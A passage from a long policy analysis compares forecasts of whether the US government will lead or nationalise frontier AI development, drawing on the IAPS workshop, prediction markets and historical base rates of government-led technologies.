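Many forecasters have published dates for transformative AI, but few have given probabilities for who will control it. The most careful estimate comes from the IAPS workshop, whose participants gave a 34% chance that a project led by the US government would build the first AIR-10. Most of the other estimates come from forecasting sites, and they range from 4% to 78%. Much of that spread comes from differences between the questions, and some comes from markets with almost no traders.

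### How the IAPS workshop worked

For *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*, published in May 2025, Anderson-Samways and Delaney listed 82 candidate participants, invited 26 and recruited 11. Six were professional forecasters. The other five were experts on US AI policy, whose past employers included the Department of Defense, a Department of Energy laboratory, the CIA and two major AI companies.

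The group met online for three hours and followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a variant of the Delphi method. In Delphi, experts answer the same questions in several rounds and work towards a consensus. IDEA doesn't require a consensus, which the organisers thought was unlikely on such a complex question and would give a false sense of certainty.

After some training in forecasting, the participants each wrote down their estimates and reasons without seeing anyone else's. They then saw the others' answers under pseudonyms, along with data on who had built earlier technologies. After a discussion led by a facilitator from RAND, each participant gave a final estimate. The headline figures are averages of these.

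Participants had to assume that AIR-10 first appears in the United States by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if it passed the test described earlier, which covers both control of training and acquisition of the finished model.

The participants also gave a 90% interval around each probability. The organisers told them to imagine a perfectly rational forecaster with all the information anyone could gather, and to give a range that they were 90% sure would contain her probability. The average range for the main question was 11–61%, so the participants thought better evidence could show that a government project was either quite unlikely or more likely than not.

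### What the participants expected

The participants divided the 34% among five kinds of project.

| Kind of project | What the government does | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | Coordinates two or more labs, public or private, in one project | 14% |
| Private contractor | Signs a voluntary contract with a single lab | 9% |
| Government lab | Runs the whole project in one lab of its own | 4% |
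| Nationalisation | Moves the project from a private lab to a government lab midway | 4% |
| Legal compulsion | Forces a single private lab to do the work | 3% |

The remaining 66% includes futures in which a lab needs a federal permit for every large training run as well as futures in which officials only buy the product, so it is not the probability that the labs keep control. The workshop produced an estimate for a centralised state project, but no guidance on how to divide the rest between soft nationalisation and lab-led development.

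The 4% estimate for nationalisation covers only a government takeover of a single lab in the middle of the decisive project. If the government merged two labs, the result would count as a consortium.

Four participants favoured the consortium because the government wouldn't want to pick a winner from several competitive companies. One pointed out that a consortium might not need money from Congress, since the labs already have their own. Another mentioned OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival that got close to AGI first and help it instead. But two participants thought rivalry between the companies would make it hard for them to work together, and two doubted that the Trump administration would want to organise such a large collaboration.

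Using a single contractor would be simpler. Two participants thought the labs might welcome a contract because it would bring money and some legal protection for work they were already doing, and might spare them harsher treatment later. Few participants expected a government lab to build superintelligence. Four said existing government labs were far behind the companies in computing power and especially in talent.

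Five of the 11 workshop participants said legal compulsion would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI, because it would be a quick way to react. This was the most widely shared comment in the workshop, but they still gave legal compulsion only a 3% probability on average. Two participants noted that the companies were trying to build AIR-10 anyway, so nobody would need to force them.

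On the main question, three participants said national security, especially competition with China, could push the government into a project. Four expected it to prefer a supporting role, and four thought AIR-10 might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government acted. Three thought officials were more likely to acquire the system after a company had finished it and they had seen what it could do. That would give the state a very powerful AI but would not meet the workshop's criterion.

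The participants also estimated who would run a government-led project if there were one. They gave a 46% chance to the armed forces or intelligence agencies, and so 54% to a civilian body such as the Department of Energy. Multiplying the 46% by the 34% chance of a government-led project gives roughly a 16% chance of a military or intelligence project. Four participants argued that the government's main reason for building the system would be national security. In favour of a civilian project, a military one might have to exclude the many foreign researchers at the leading labs, and the Department of Energy has more supercomputers. Several participants at first overlooked the condition that the project be government-led, and the organisers had to discard their answers.

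### How far to trust the 34%

The forecasters gave an average of 28% and the policy experts 40%. People who have worked at the Pentagon or the CIA may know better than outsiders what the government can do, or they may overrate its readiness to do it. The organisers cite evidence that the best forecasters beat subject experts over periods of about a year, but there is much less evidence for ten-year periods. The groups were also tiny, and if one of the five experts had answered 30 points lower, the expert average would have fallen by six points.

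Discussion did little to change the participants' estimates. Their first answers accounted for about 90% of the variation in their final ones (an R² of 0.9), though this shows only that they kept roughly the same positions relative to each other. The R² would be the same if everyone had moved up by ten points. Eight of the 11 did raise their estimates after seeing the historical data, but on average the changes were fairly small and the intervals stayed about 50 points wide. The two participants with the lowest final estimates became less certain, and one widened their range from 2–16% to 0–35%.

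Anderson-Samways and Delaney conclude that the question is very hard, and that a reader who relies on intuition instead of the result will probably do worse. Three hours is not long, though, and people who already work on AI policy had presumably heard most of the arguments.

The organisers also tried three other statistical methods of combining the answers, which gave broadly similar results. This suggests that the estimate doesn't depend much on the method, but none of the methods can correct a mistake that most participants shared. The evidence that Delphi methods work over years or decades comes from two studies, and the evidence that good forecasters stay accurate over long periods comes from one, which covered things that change slowly and rarely, unlike AI policy. The organisers therefore warn that the true range of uncertainty could be wider than 11–61%.

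The 34% also depends on the threshold. One participant expected labs to "easily break it without any government attention", and several thought officials would care more about later systems that are closer to superintelligence, so the 34% shouldn't be used for those systems.

Finally, the 34% is an average over every arrival date up to 2035. The participants who thought AIR-10 might arrive within several years treated early arrival as a reason for a lower estimate. The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Anyone who accepts that forecast should, by the participants' reasoning, start below 34%, unless they think faster progress will also frighten the government into acting sooner.

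### Metaculus on who builds the first AGI

Anderson-Samways and Delaney contrast their result with a figure from Metaculus, where members submit probabilities without betting money. When they wrote, Metaculus forecasters gave a 13% chance that a government project would develop transformative AI. This figure apparently comes from the question about types of research group described earlier. By July 2025, the Metaculus estimate was 15% for a government and 76% for a for-profit company. The shares for all options, including non-profits and universities, added up to 106%, so the government's share was about 14% after rescaling the total to 100%.

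Forecasters on Metaculus have answered a similar question, *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021). Their estimate of the probability that a government project will develop the first AGI barely changed between October 2024, when it was 10%, and October 2026, when it was 11%. The 2026 estimate for a for-profit company was 87%. Forecasters may have considered the events of those two years and seen no reason to change their minds. But the number of people who had ever answered rose only from 90 to 97, so it may also be that few of them returned to the question.

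Metaculus members expected a government effort of some kind. In October 2026, their median date for the launch of a "Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI" was February 2028, with a range from July 2026 to July 2033. Their median date for the first general AI was November 2030. They gave a government project only an 11% chance of building it, even though they expected a large project to begin more than two years earlier. Different people answered these two questions, but both answers can be right, because a project might start too late, pay private companies to do the work, or lose to them.

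They also estimated that the first superintelligent AI would follow a weak form of AGI by about 28 months, with a range from eight months to almost ten years. A government that did not respond to weak AGI might therefore have two years to catch up, although one year is possible under Davidson's model, cited earlier.

Most forecasters don't expect the winning company to rival the state. *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024) stood at 6% in November 2025, as did a related question about one AI company dominating the world economy. These figures are consistent with a future in which a company builds AGI and the government soon benefits from it, or one in which AGI is less decisive than Aschenbrenner thinks.

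### Bets on nationalisation

Manifold, where people bet with play money, has the most detailed question on nationalisation. Nathan Young, who wrote it, set a deadline of 1 January 2030 and gave separate criteria for hard and soft nationalisation.

A hard nationalisation requires the government to have majority ownership or comprehensive control of a company. The government has comprehensive control if, for example, most of these conditions hold: all staff become federal employees with security clearances, the government appoints or approves the executives, it owns and classifies all the research, and it is the only legal distributor of the company's products.

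For a soft nationalisation, at least one condition has to hold in two of these three categories:

- Management: permanent government liaisons with broad oversight authority, at least two voting board members whom the government appoints, or federal approval of executives.
- Operations: licences for large training runs, permits for large amounts of computing power, security clearances for some researchers, cybersecurity rules stricter than the industry's norm, compulsory sharing of research with federal agencies before publication, or government approval of certain customers.
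- Finance: special shares with a veto over major decisions, more than 25% of the voting shares, or a profit cap or compulsory profit-sharing.

A 5% stake like the one OpenAI offered would count towards the financial category only if it came with a veto or a share of the profits.

The table below shows Manifold prices in September 2025. A hard nationalisation also counts as a soft one, so the first column includes the second.

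| Company | Soft nationalisation | Hard nationalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier AI company | 78% | 47% |
| OpenAI | 49% | 21% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 39% | 19% |
| xAI | 56% | 30% |
| Any other frontier AI company | 64% | 39% |

Subtracting one column from the other gives rough probabilities for the industry of 47% for hard nationalisation, 31% for soft nationalisation only, and 22% for neither. These estimates are not conditional on transformative AI being developed.

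The company that the government takes over doesn't need to be a leader either. The question's threshold for a "frontier" company is a trillion parameters, $10 million of computing and 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in training, which is low by the standards of late 2026. That may explain why traders thought hard nationalisation more likely for some unnamed company than for OpenAI or Anthropic. But only nine people had traded, so the difference may be due to chance.

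Young's question also exists on Metaculus, as *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024). By October 2025 three people had answered it, and their estimate for a soft nationalisation of any frontier company was 75%. This is close to Manifold's 78% but does little to confirm it, because the estimates for individual companies differ widely. The estimate for xAI was 25% on Metaculus and 56% on Manifold, and for other companies it was 34% and 64%.

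A busier Manifold market, *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies*, runs until 2030. It defines control as managerial authority that is dominant, though not necessarily complete, and counts state governments as well as the federal one. The price jumped 15 points on the day Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*. It stood at 37% in November 2024 and had fallen to 21% by February 2026, with 88 traders. If the risk per year had stayed the same, the price would still have dropped to about 30% because less time remained. The rest of the fall suggests that traders had become more doubtful.

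Manifold's question about functional control, described earlier, stood at 14% for Anthropic in April 2026. It had four traders and a deadline at the end of 2027.

Kalshi, an exchange where Americans bet real money, has a contract on whether the US government will take "operational control" of any private AI company or project before 2030. Its price was 37% on 18 March 2026 (PredictMarketCap, 2026) and 40% a month later, according to Octagon AI. Metaculus has a similarly worded question with a deadline one year earlier. The estimate there was 20% in November 2025 and 23% in Metaculus' June 2026 listing.

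Markets on government ownership of AI companies are a poor guide to government control, and their prices can quickly become outdated. In December 2025, seven traders on Manifold's *US govt owns >=5% equity in OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet or Meta* gave a 10% chance that this would happen by the end of 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that by July OpenAI had offered the government a stake, though Anthropic had not discussed one. OpenAI's offer was for 5%, which is the market's threshold. An offer is not a completed deal, but it is reason enough not to rely on the December price.

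### Why thin markets mislead

A market price is informative when people who know better can make money by correcting it. That requires someone to bet against, a reasonable sum to win and a payout that isn't too far away, and most markets on nationalisation have none of these.

By April 2026, traders had exchanged 419 contracts in the Kalshi market. Each contract pays out one dollar, so the two sides together had staked only about $400. The price fell nine points on 16 April and rose nine points two days later, and Octagon AI found no news to explain either move. One person with a small budget could have caused both. By comparison, an analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026) found that the median market on risks such as wars and bank failures had $82,000 of trading.

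The analysis, by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, covers Kalshi and Polymarket, another large exchange. It found that among markets lasting 90 days or more, those with more trading were more accurate, but it found no clear relationship for shorter markets. This suggests that contracts on nationalisation may be less accurate, because they run for years and attract little money. The author also judged the existing AI markets too low in quality to help anyone make a decision, though most of those markets are about which company will have the best model on a given date.

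The lack of interest reflects a weak incentive to fund such markets. *Mantic Monday* quotes Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, on three groups who are willing to lose money in a prediction market: people who bet on foolish opinions, people who are buying insurance, and people who subsidise a market because they want the information. *Mantic Monday* explains that the last group can't stop everyone else from using the information it pays for. If a think tank spent $50,000 on a good market for AI nationalisation, every other think tank could use the results for free.

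A distant deadline also makes the price less informative. In April 2026 a bet against a government takeover cost 62 cents on Kalshi and would pay a dollar in January 2030. Suppose a trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere and the exchange paid no interest on her stake. Her 62 cents would grow to about 72 cents elsewhere, so the bet is worth making only if she thinks the chance of a takeover is below 28%. Likewise, a 40-cent bet on a takeover is worth making only if she thinks the chance is above 46%. Traders whose estimates fall between 28% and 46% have no reason to bet, so the price can stay at 40% without reflecting anyone's considered view. Interest on open bets would narrow this range, but few professionals would study the Defense Production Act to win a share of $400.

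Traders on a play-money site may not return to a market after betting. Young's market on Manifold stood at 78% and 45% for any company in January 2025, and at 78% and 47% eight months later. The government became Intel's largest shareholder during that time, and careful traders would probably have found some reason to move at least one of the numbers by more than two points.

Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized* is even less informative. In January 2025 it had three traders. The probability was 31% for 2028, 2029 and 2030, and exactly 50% for every later year. Manifold markets usually start at 50%, so probably nobody had bet on the later years.

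Market odds can also fall without any news, simply because less time remains before the deadline. The Motley Fool's *Will Trump Nationalize SpaceX?* reported in July 2026 that the odds of the government nationalising SpaceX, which owns xAI, by January 2027 had fallen from about 11% in August 2025 to 4%, though it called such odds "just guesses". If the monthly risk had stayed constant, an 11% chance over 17 months would still have become a 4% chance over the remaining six.

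AI adds another difficulty to long-term questions, which is that forecasters may have little reason to be careful. The Metaculus question about a government project is not due to be settled until the end of 2099, and a forecaster who expects superintelligence to transform the world may doubt that anyone will be checking her score then. Someone betting real money on a takeover might likewise wonder what a dollar would be worth afterwards.

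### Comparing the figures

Placed side by side, the published figures look as if they contradict each other.

| Event | Deadline | Probability | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-led project builds the first AIR-10, if it first appears in the US (IAPS) | End of 2035 | 34% | May 2025 |
| Government project develops the first AGI (Metaculus) | None | 11% | October 2026 |
| US government controls any US AI company or project (Metaculus) | End of 2028 | 23% | June 2026 |
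| US government has operational control of any AI company or project (Kalshi) | End of 2029 | 40% | April 2026 |
| Government controls OpenAI or its major technologies (Manifold) | End of 2029 | 21% | February 2026 |
| Hard nationalisation of any frontier company (Manifold) | End of 2029 | 47% | September 2025 |
| Soft or hard nationalisation of any frontier company (Manifold) | End of 2029 | 78% | September 2025 |

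The gap between 34% and 11% matters most because only these two rows are about who builds the decisive system. Most of the gap could come from different definitions of a government project. In the IAPS figure, 12 of the 34 points come from private labs working for the government under contract or compulsion. On Metaculus, such a company would most naturally count as for-profit. Another 8 points come from government labs and nationalisation, which would count as a government project under any definition. The remaining 14 points are for consortia, which could count as either. Under the Metaculus definition, the IAPS participants' estimate would therefore be between 8% and 22%, a range that includes 11%.

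The two groups disagree much less than the headline figures suggest, and mostly about what to call a private lab that builds AGI on the government's orders. Metaculus forecasters were still probably somewhat more sceptical about an American state project than the IAPS participants were. Their question gives governments more chances to succeed, because it also covers projects in China and elsewhere and has no deadline.

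Metaculus and Kalshi differ partly because Kalshi's deadline is a year later. Metaculus's 23% chance over the two and a half years to the end of 2028 works out to about 10% a year. Another year at that rate would bring the total to about 31%, compared with 40% on Kalshi. The remaining gap of nine points is no larger than the Kalshi price's movement in a single day.

Some differences have no such explanation. In September 2025, nine traders on Manifold's market *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* gave a 23% chance that the government would take ownership or control of a major lab. Extending the deadline by a year at the same rate would raise this to about 29%, but Young's market for hard nationalisation stood at 47%. Young's question includes smaller companies, which might raise the estimate by a few percentage points, though his test of control is stricter.

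Prices in January 2025 were no more consistent. In two separate questions, Manifold traders put the chance of a top US lab being nationalised by 2030 at 42%, and the chance of any frontier lab in the United States or Britain being nationalised by 2035 at 44%. The second estimate was only two points higher, even though it covered five more years, a second country and more companies. Relying on just one of these markets could be misleading, because its price may reflect the habits of a few traders.

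I therefore give the IAPS estimate much more weight than any of the markets, even though it is older and only 11 people took part. Its participants had to give reasons and its definition is precise, while the markets mostly show that informed amateurs don't consider a government takeover far-fetched. The Metaculus figure of 11% is a useful second estimate from a larger group, as long as readers remember what it leaves out.

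### No published four-way split

Nobody appears to have published probabilities for all four outcomes: a centralised state project, soft nationalisation, lab-led development and no transformative AI. The people with the most developed views have usually estimated only one of them. Aschenbrenner gives dates for a state project but doesn't say how likely he is to be wrong. *Soft Nationalization* gives no numbers, and Anderson-Samways and Delaney describe its analysis as deliberately non-probabilistic. Kokotajlo's 10–20% for a long plateau and Alexander's dates for AGI concern only the outcome with no transformative AI.

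These estimates can't be combined into a single split between governments, public-private arrangements and private labs. Adding the workshop's 34% for a state project to Manifold's 78% for soft nationalisation gives more than 100%. Subtracting hard nationalisation from the 78% first leaves 31%, which looks more reasonable, but the 34% is conditional on AIR-10 having arrived and the 31% isn't. A consortium that passes the IAPS test might also count as soft nationalisation on Manifold, because its labs could remain private companies.

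Estimates of a deliberate pause are also hard to compare because they use different deadlines. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. Alexander gives about a 40% chance of a well-designed pause before AI becomes too powerful to stop. The two estimates may be consistent if he expects the agreement to come in the 2030s, but not if superintelligence arrives in 2028.

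The largest gap in the forecasts concerns public-private arrangements. No published estimate gives the probability that the state will have binding power inside a private lab when that lab builds a transformative system. The closest is a Metaculus question on whether the government will require security clearances for the people who lead research on the top models at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic before 2028. In late 2025 the estimate was 36%. Compulsory clearances would give officials a say over who works in the lab, which is enough for soft nationalisation under the stricter boundary suggested earlier. Other powers, such as permits for training runs, would also be enough, so the chance that at least one of these powers would be in force before 2028 should have been higher than 36%. But that estimate is a year old, and the government now has only about 13 months left to impose any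 of them before 2028.

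## How often governments led comparable technologies

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no record of who tends to do it. Forecasters in this position usually look at similar past cases, which they call a reference class. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. Someone about to renovate her kitchen can do the same by asking how long her neighbours' renovations took. Those times will include delays from problems, such as late deliveries and burst pipes, that she would have left out of her own plan.

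Arguments about AI are also incomplete. A reader may finish Aschenbrenner's chapter sure that the government will take charge, or Anthropic's accounts sure that it won't. A base rate gives both readers the same starting point, and each then has to explain why AI should be different.

The most useful data come from the IAPS workshop. For *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney compiled 35 American innovations and counted how many passed their test for being government-led. The workshop participants saw these data before giving their final estimates, which averaged 34%.

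### Five lists of innovations

A past case is useful only if it shares a feature with AIR-10 that could affect who builds it. Anderson-Samways and Delaney chose five such features and took the cases for each from an existing list.

| Reference class | What qualifies | Why it might matter | US-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Many uses, with effects across the economy | Companies can profit from them | 40% |
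| Ambitious science and engineering | Difficult but feasible goals of a serious research field | Companies may avoid uncertain pay-offs | 63% |
| Dual-use technologies | Both beneficial and harmful applications | Companies and governments both want them | 57% |
| Megaprojects | Cost above 0.1% of US GDP | The government has the most money | 78% |
| Past AI systems | American, historically significant and cited over 1,000 times | Private firms may go on leading because they led before | 23% |

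The list of general-purpose technologies comes from an economic history by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar. Anderson-Samways and Delaney dropped technologies that predate the industrial revolution and those that several countries developed, such as electricity, railways and the car. That seems to leave five: the aeroplane, mass production, the computer, the Internet and biotechnology. A 40% share would then mean two of the five, presumably the computer and the Internet.

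The megaprojects come from a database of engineering and infrastructure costs. The Apollo programme and SAGE, a Cold War computer system for warning of Soviet bombers, are both large enough to qualify. The atomic bomb is also among the 35 cases and would fit three of the classes, since it was ambitious, dual-use and very expensive. For past AI systems, the organisers filtered Epoch AI's list of notable models. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, is the kind of model that would pass the filter.

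### How much the weights matter

Any technology belongs to many reference classes, and the share of technologies that governments led differs from one class to the next. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and no formula solves it. AIR-10 is both an AI system and a very expensive project, so a forecaster has to decide which similarity matters more.

The organisers therefore gave participants an interactive tool for choosing how much weight to give each class. The tool uses a linear regression to estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the chance that the government led, and then to predict that chance for AIR-10. With equal weights, it gives 59% (90% interval 21–88%). The plain average of the five shares is lower, at 52%, because it doesn't try to separate the features' effects.

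A plain weighted average is easier to check by hand and shows how far the answer can move.

| How a reader weights the classes | Chance of a US-led project |
|---|---|
| Past AI systems only | 23% |
| 70% on past AI, the rest split equally | 34% |
| 50% on past AI, the rest split equally | 41% |
| Equal weights | 52% |
| 50% on megaprojects, the rest split equally | 62% |
| Megaprojects only | 78% |

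Putting 70% of the weight on past AI would give the workshop's 34%, but the participants didn't describe their reasoning that way. Those who named the classes that had raised their estimates mentioned megaprojects three times, dual-use technologies twice and ambitious projects once. They raised their estimates only a little, so their existing beliefs about today's AI industry probably still influenced them more than the history did.

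Averaging across the five classes suggests a 77% chance that the armed forces or intelligence agencies would control a state project. The participants estimated 46%, but they hadn't seen the 77% figure because the organisers hadn't yet calculated it.

### No takeovers midway

None of the 35 cases involved nationalising a project midway through. When the government led, it mostly used consortia or private contracts. The consortia included the Manhattan Project and ARPANET, the research network that preceded the Internet, and the private contracts included those for Lockheed Martin's fighter jets. At this stage of the workshop, five participants raised their estimate for a consortium, more than did so for any other arrangement.

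An event that hasn't happened in 35 cases could still happen in the next one. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate that chance, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The result is 1 in 37, or just under 3%, close to the participants' 4%. Tom Davidson, who discusses the rule in a report on AI timelines for the foundation Open Philanthropy, thinks its estimates are much too high for ambitious research, because it assumes even odds of success before the first attempt. Even odds would also be too high a starting estimate for a government takeover.

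The record may also understate the risk that a government will take over a private AI project. A government can do this midway only if a company is already close to success, and no company was close to an atomic bomb in 1941 or a moon landing in 1961. Frontier AI labs are much further along, and the US government has seized companies for other reasons.

### A lower estimate from related data

*Will the US government control the first AGI*, a study on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a base rate of 28%. It counts the government as in control if the government can make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. A joint project with companies or other countries can count as control, and the government doesn't need to own all the intellectual property. The government's regulatory powers over AI when the study appeared would not be enough.

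The study uses the equivalent of 27.5 innovations from 1886 to 2023, in three of the same classes: general-purpose, ambitious and dual-use technologies. When the government shared control with other organisations, it gets partial credit, so the computer counts as one-third government-controlled. The study then splits the cases in two ways.

| Innovations | Government-controlled | Share |
|---|---|---|
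| All | 7.7 of 27.5 | 28% |
| From a world war or the Cold War | 5.4 of 15.5 | 35% |
| From peacetime | 2.3 of 12 | 19% |
| Cost equivalent to over $1 billion today, as a share of GDP | 3 of 8 | 38% |
| Cheaper | 4.7 of 19.5 | 24% |

Training a frontier model is expensive, so the author suggests counting each costly case three times, which raises the base rate from 28% to 31%. The author also estimates the base rate under two scenarios for relations with China. It is about 30% if the next ten years are a cold war and most later years are peaceful, and about 20% if the next ten years are peaceful. Both figures allow for a fairly high chance that AGI takes more than ten years. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2028 can instead use the cold-war rate of 35% or the peacetime rate of 19%, depending on whether she counts the present rivalry as a cold war.

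These differences rest on very few cases. Recoding one expensive project as private would cut the government-led share of expensive projects from 38% to 25%, about the same as for cheap ones. Recoding two or three wartime cases would remove the gap between wartime and peacetime.

Anderson-Samways compiled the original data for both projects, so the 28% is not independent support for the workshop's 34%. The results still differ considerably. In the three classes that the studies share, the IAPS figures average 53%, almost twice as high as 28%.

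The two figures differ partly because they measure different things. The IAPS data leave out technologies that were not purely American, while the Forum study includes the car, a German invention, and scores it zero for US government control. The Forum study's 28% is therefore closer to the chance that the US government controls the first AGI anywhere in the world. If two-thirds of the innovations were American, for instance, the share among those would be about 42%. The studies also use different tests of control, and Anderson-Samways and Delaney may have revised some of the earlier judgments.

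The studies also seem to disagree about contractors, though probably more about how to label them than about what happened. Contractors were common in the IAPS data but completed only 22% of the government-controlled innovations in the Forum study. The Forum study counts the Manhattan Project's scientists as government employees, even if they came from universities or companies, whereas the workshop's organisers call the project a consortium.

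### Has the government stopped leading?

Many people think the Manhattan and Apollo projects belong to an era that ended with the Cold War. One workshop participant said that the government had led relatively few technology projects since then. If that is right, a base rate of government leadership that includes the 1940s and 1960s is too high for the 2020s.

*Will the US government control the first AGI* looks for this decline by plotting the government's share over time, in groups of three innovations. The share peaks around 1945 but shows no obvious downward trend afterwards. With so few innovations in each group, though, even a large decline could be hidden by chance variation.

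The Congressional Research Service reported that America's share of the world's research spending fell from 69% in 1960 to 31% in 2020, but the 69% seems to come from misreading a chart that covered only the G7 countries. The author compared seven large economies in each period and found a smaller fall, from 52% in 1961 to 39% in 2020, but cautions that the data are incomplete and fluctuate a good deal.

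This corrects an exaggerated claim, but it doesn't settle whether the US government has withdrawn from leading research. America's share of world spending could fall or stay the same whether the government or companies led the major projects at home. The author recognises that the government's share of American innovation is a separate question and leaves it open.

Research budgets are better evidence of a decline. Leung, quoted in the study, wrote in 2019 that the five largest American defence contractors together spent less than half as much on research as a company like Microsoft or Google did alone. The armed forces now often have to buy the best software from firms that earn most of their money from other customers.

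The gap between 35% in wartime and 19% in peacetime could also reflect a decline in state leadership over time. The author admits that the split mostly separates the years from the First World War to the end of the Cold War from all others, so something else about those decades might explain the gap, but favours war as the explanation because many of the wartime innovations had a clear military purpose. That is reasonable, and it would mean that state leadership could return if relations with China got much worse. If the cause was instead that companies used to be too small to pay for frontier research, a new cold war would make less difference.

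### Which stage of a technology counts?

A commenter on the Forum study called its data "sketchy" and said the study applied the idea of government control poorly. The study scores the aeroplane as zero, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman all worked for the government during the Second World War. It also scores decoding the human genome as zero, although the government started, directed and mostly funded the Human Genome Project.

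The author replied that nearly all the scores came from Anderson-Samways, who treats the Wright brothers as the inventors of the aeroplane, and that the brothers had no government ties at the time. The critic answered that by this standard the government can't control AI either, because academics invented neural networks decades ago with little government involvement.

Whether a government counts as having led a technology can depend on which stage of its development is scored. The Wright brothers built their first aeroplane privately, but the B-29 bomber was a wartime government programme that cost more than the atomic bomb. A state-built superintelligence would be more like the B-29, since it would use methods that private researchers had already invented. A dataset that scores each technology at its first appearance will therefore tend to understate how often governments led the version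 that changed the balance of power.

The computer is hard to score at any stage. In 1943 the US Army hired the University of Pennsylvania to build ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to calculate artillery tables. The first real program it ran was a calculation for a thermonuclear bomb. The Army commissioned and used the machine, but academics designed and built it, and companies later built the computer industry. A score of one-third is a fair compromise, but a half or one would also be fair.

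Federal funding makes these judgments even harder, because the government can pay for research without controlling the technology that results. The National Academies trace the Internet to ARPANET, and the time-shared minicomputers of the 1970s to research that the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation had supported. The government paid for much of the research behind minicomputers, but it didn't decide which models companies built or who could buy them. If funding alone counted as leadership, the base rate would be much higher, but it would no longer measure who was in charge.

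The paper suggests it would be better to score each technology at several stages and give more weight to the stages that matter most for AGI. Nobody seems to have done this. Doing so would reduce the arguments about aeroplanes, though researchers would still have to agree on whether training a frontier model is more like inventing the aeroplane or producing bombers.

### Few cases, some of them counted twice

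The IAPS percentages are less reliable than they look because they seem to rest on few cases. The smallest whole numbers that would produce them are two of five general-purpose technologies, five of eight ambitious projects, four of seven dual-use technologies, seven of nine megaprojects and three of 13 past AI systems. If these counts are right, reclassifying the aeroplane alone would raise the general-purpose share from 40% to 60%.

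Those counts add up to 42, but the dataset has only 35 innovations, so some must appear in more than one class. Overlap is reasonable, since technologies can have several features, but it means the five classes are not independent evidence. For example, if the atomic bomb is in three classes, it affects the equal-weights average three times, while an AI system that appears only once has much less influence.

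The gap between 23% and 78% is still probably not due to chance alone. If the cases were random samples, a standard calculation (the Wilson method) would give 90% intervals of about 10–46% for past AI and 50–92% for megaprojects. But the samples aren't random, because people compiled these lists from technologies they considered important, and a project the size of Apollo is hard to forget. Some important technologies are still missing. The Forum study notes that the data include neither CRISPR gene editing nor the F-35 fighter.

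The lists also leave out failures. This is less of a problem for the workshop's question, which is conditional on somebody building AIR-10, so the relevant comparison is with technologies that were built. A forecaster estimating whether a state project would succeed would also need to count the government projects that failed.

The requirement of 1,000 citations also biases the sample of past AI systems towards published ones that researchers have had years to cite. Secret military systems and models that a company uses only internally can't qualify. If the government had led some important classified AI work, the 23% would be too low.

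### Frontier AI already has an industry

Past megaprojects are a weaker guide to who will build superintelligence because private money funds frontier AI. Epoch AI describes an AI Manhattan Project as one that the government starts, that pools private computing resources, and that spends a share of GDP on computing similar to the peak of the Manhattan or Apollo projects. Companies may already have reached that level of spending without a government project or any pooling. Tunguz, in *Just how much are we spending on AI*, puts investment in AI infrastructure at 1.6% of American GDP, compared with 0.9% for the Manhattan Project in 1945 and 0.7% for Apollo in 1966. These are an investor's rough figures, and the AI total covers many competing firms.

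Factories and data centres accounted for nearly two-thirds of the American megaprojects that started construction between 2020 and 2025, according to Martin of the construction data firm Dodge. Dodge probably defines a megaproject much more broadly than the IAPS data does, and some of these factories received subsidies. Even so, the 78% government share from the Apollo era is probably too high now that companies routinely build projects this large.

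Past AI systems are the closest match on this point because private firms have led the field for years. But most of the systems on that list cost far less than today's models and had little military value, so officials had no strong reason to take charge of them. The 23% is therefore a reasonable estimate if officials continue to see AI as a commercial product, but probably too low if they come to see it as a weapon.

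### Choosing a starting point

Davidson had a similar problem when he estimated how long AGI would take to develop. He found no highly relevant reference class with plenty of good data, so he combined several weak ones, weighted them by relevance and treated the result as a rough guide. He calls all his arguments from past cases "fairly weak" but thinks they made his estimate more reasonable.

By that standard, a forecaster could start between 25% and 50% for a US-led project, assuming that an American developer builds the first transformative system. The lower end puts nearly all the weight on past AI, and the upper end weights the five classes almost equally. The history doesn't support a precise figure within that range, but it is evidence against extreme estimates. The government led a substantial minority of cases even in the class where it led least often, so putting a state project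 at 3% requires a strong argument that AI is unlike its predecessors. It would take an equally strong argument to call a state project inevitable, because companies built some of the most expensive and dangerous technologies on these lists.

Like the workshop's forecast, the base rates do not cover soft nationalisation, because both studies behind them measure only whether the government led or controlled a project.

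A forecaster should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If she gives past AI the most weight because private firms already dominate the field, she shouldn't lower her estimate again for that reason. She shouldn't average the base rates with the workshop's 34% as if they were separate findings, because most of the participants had already raised their estimates after seeing the data.

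## Whether the US government could take over an AI company

The US government has taken over private businesses before, including the railways in 1917, the retailer Montgomery Ward in 1944 and most of the steel industry in 1952. Aschenbrenner assumes that it would find a way to do the same with the AI labs if it had to, but *Soft Nationalization* calls government consolidation of frontier AI "legally, politically, and practically unlikely". This is the first point on which the forecasts disagree, and readers can partly check who is right because the laws and most of the prices are public.

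How useful each legal power would be for a centralised state project depends on whether it gives officials authority over training, a copy of the finished model, or both.

### Orders under the Defense Production Act

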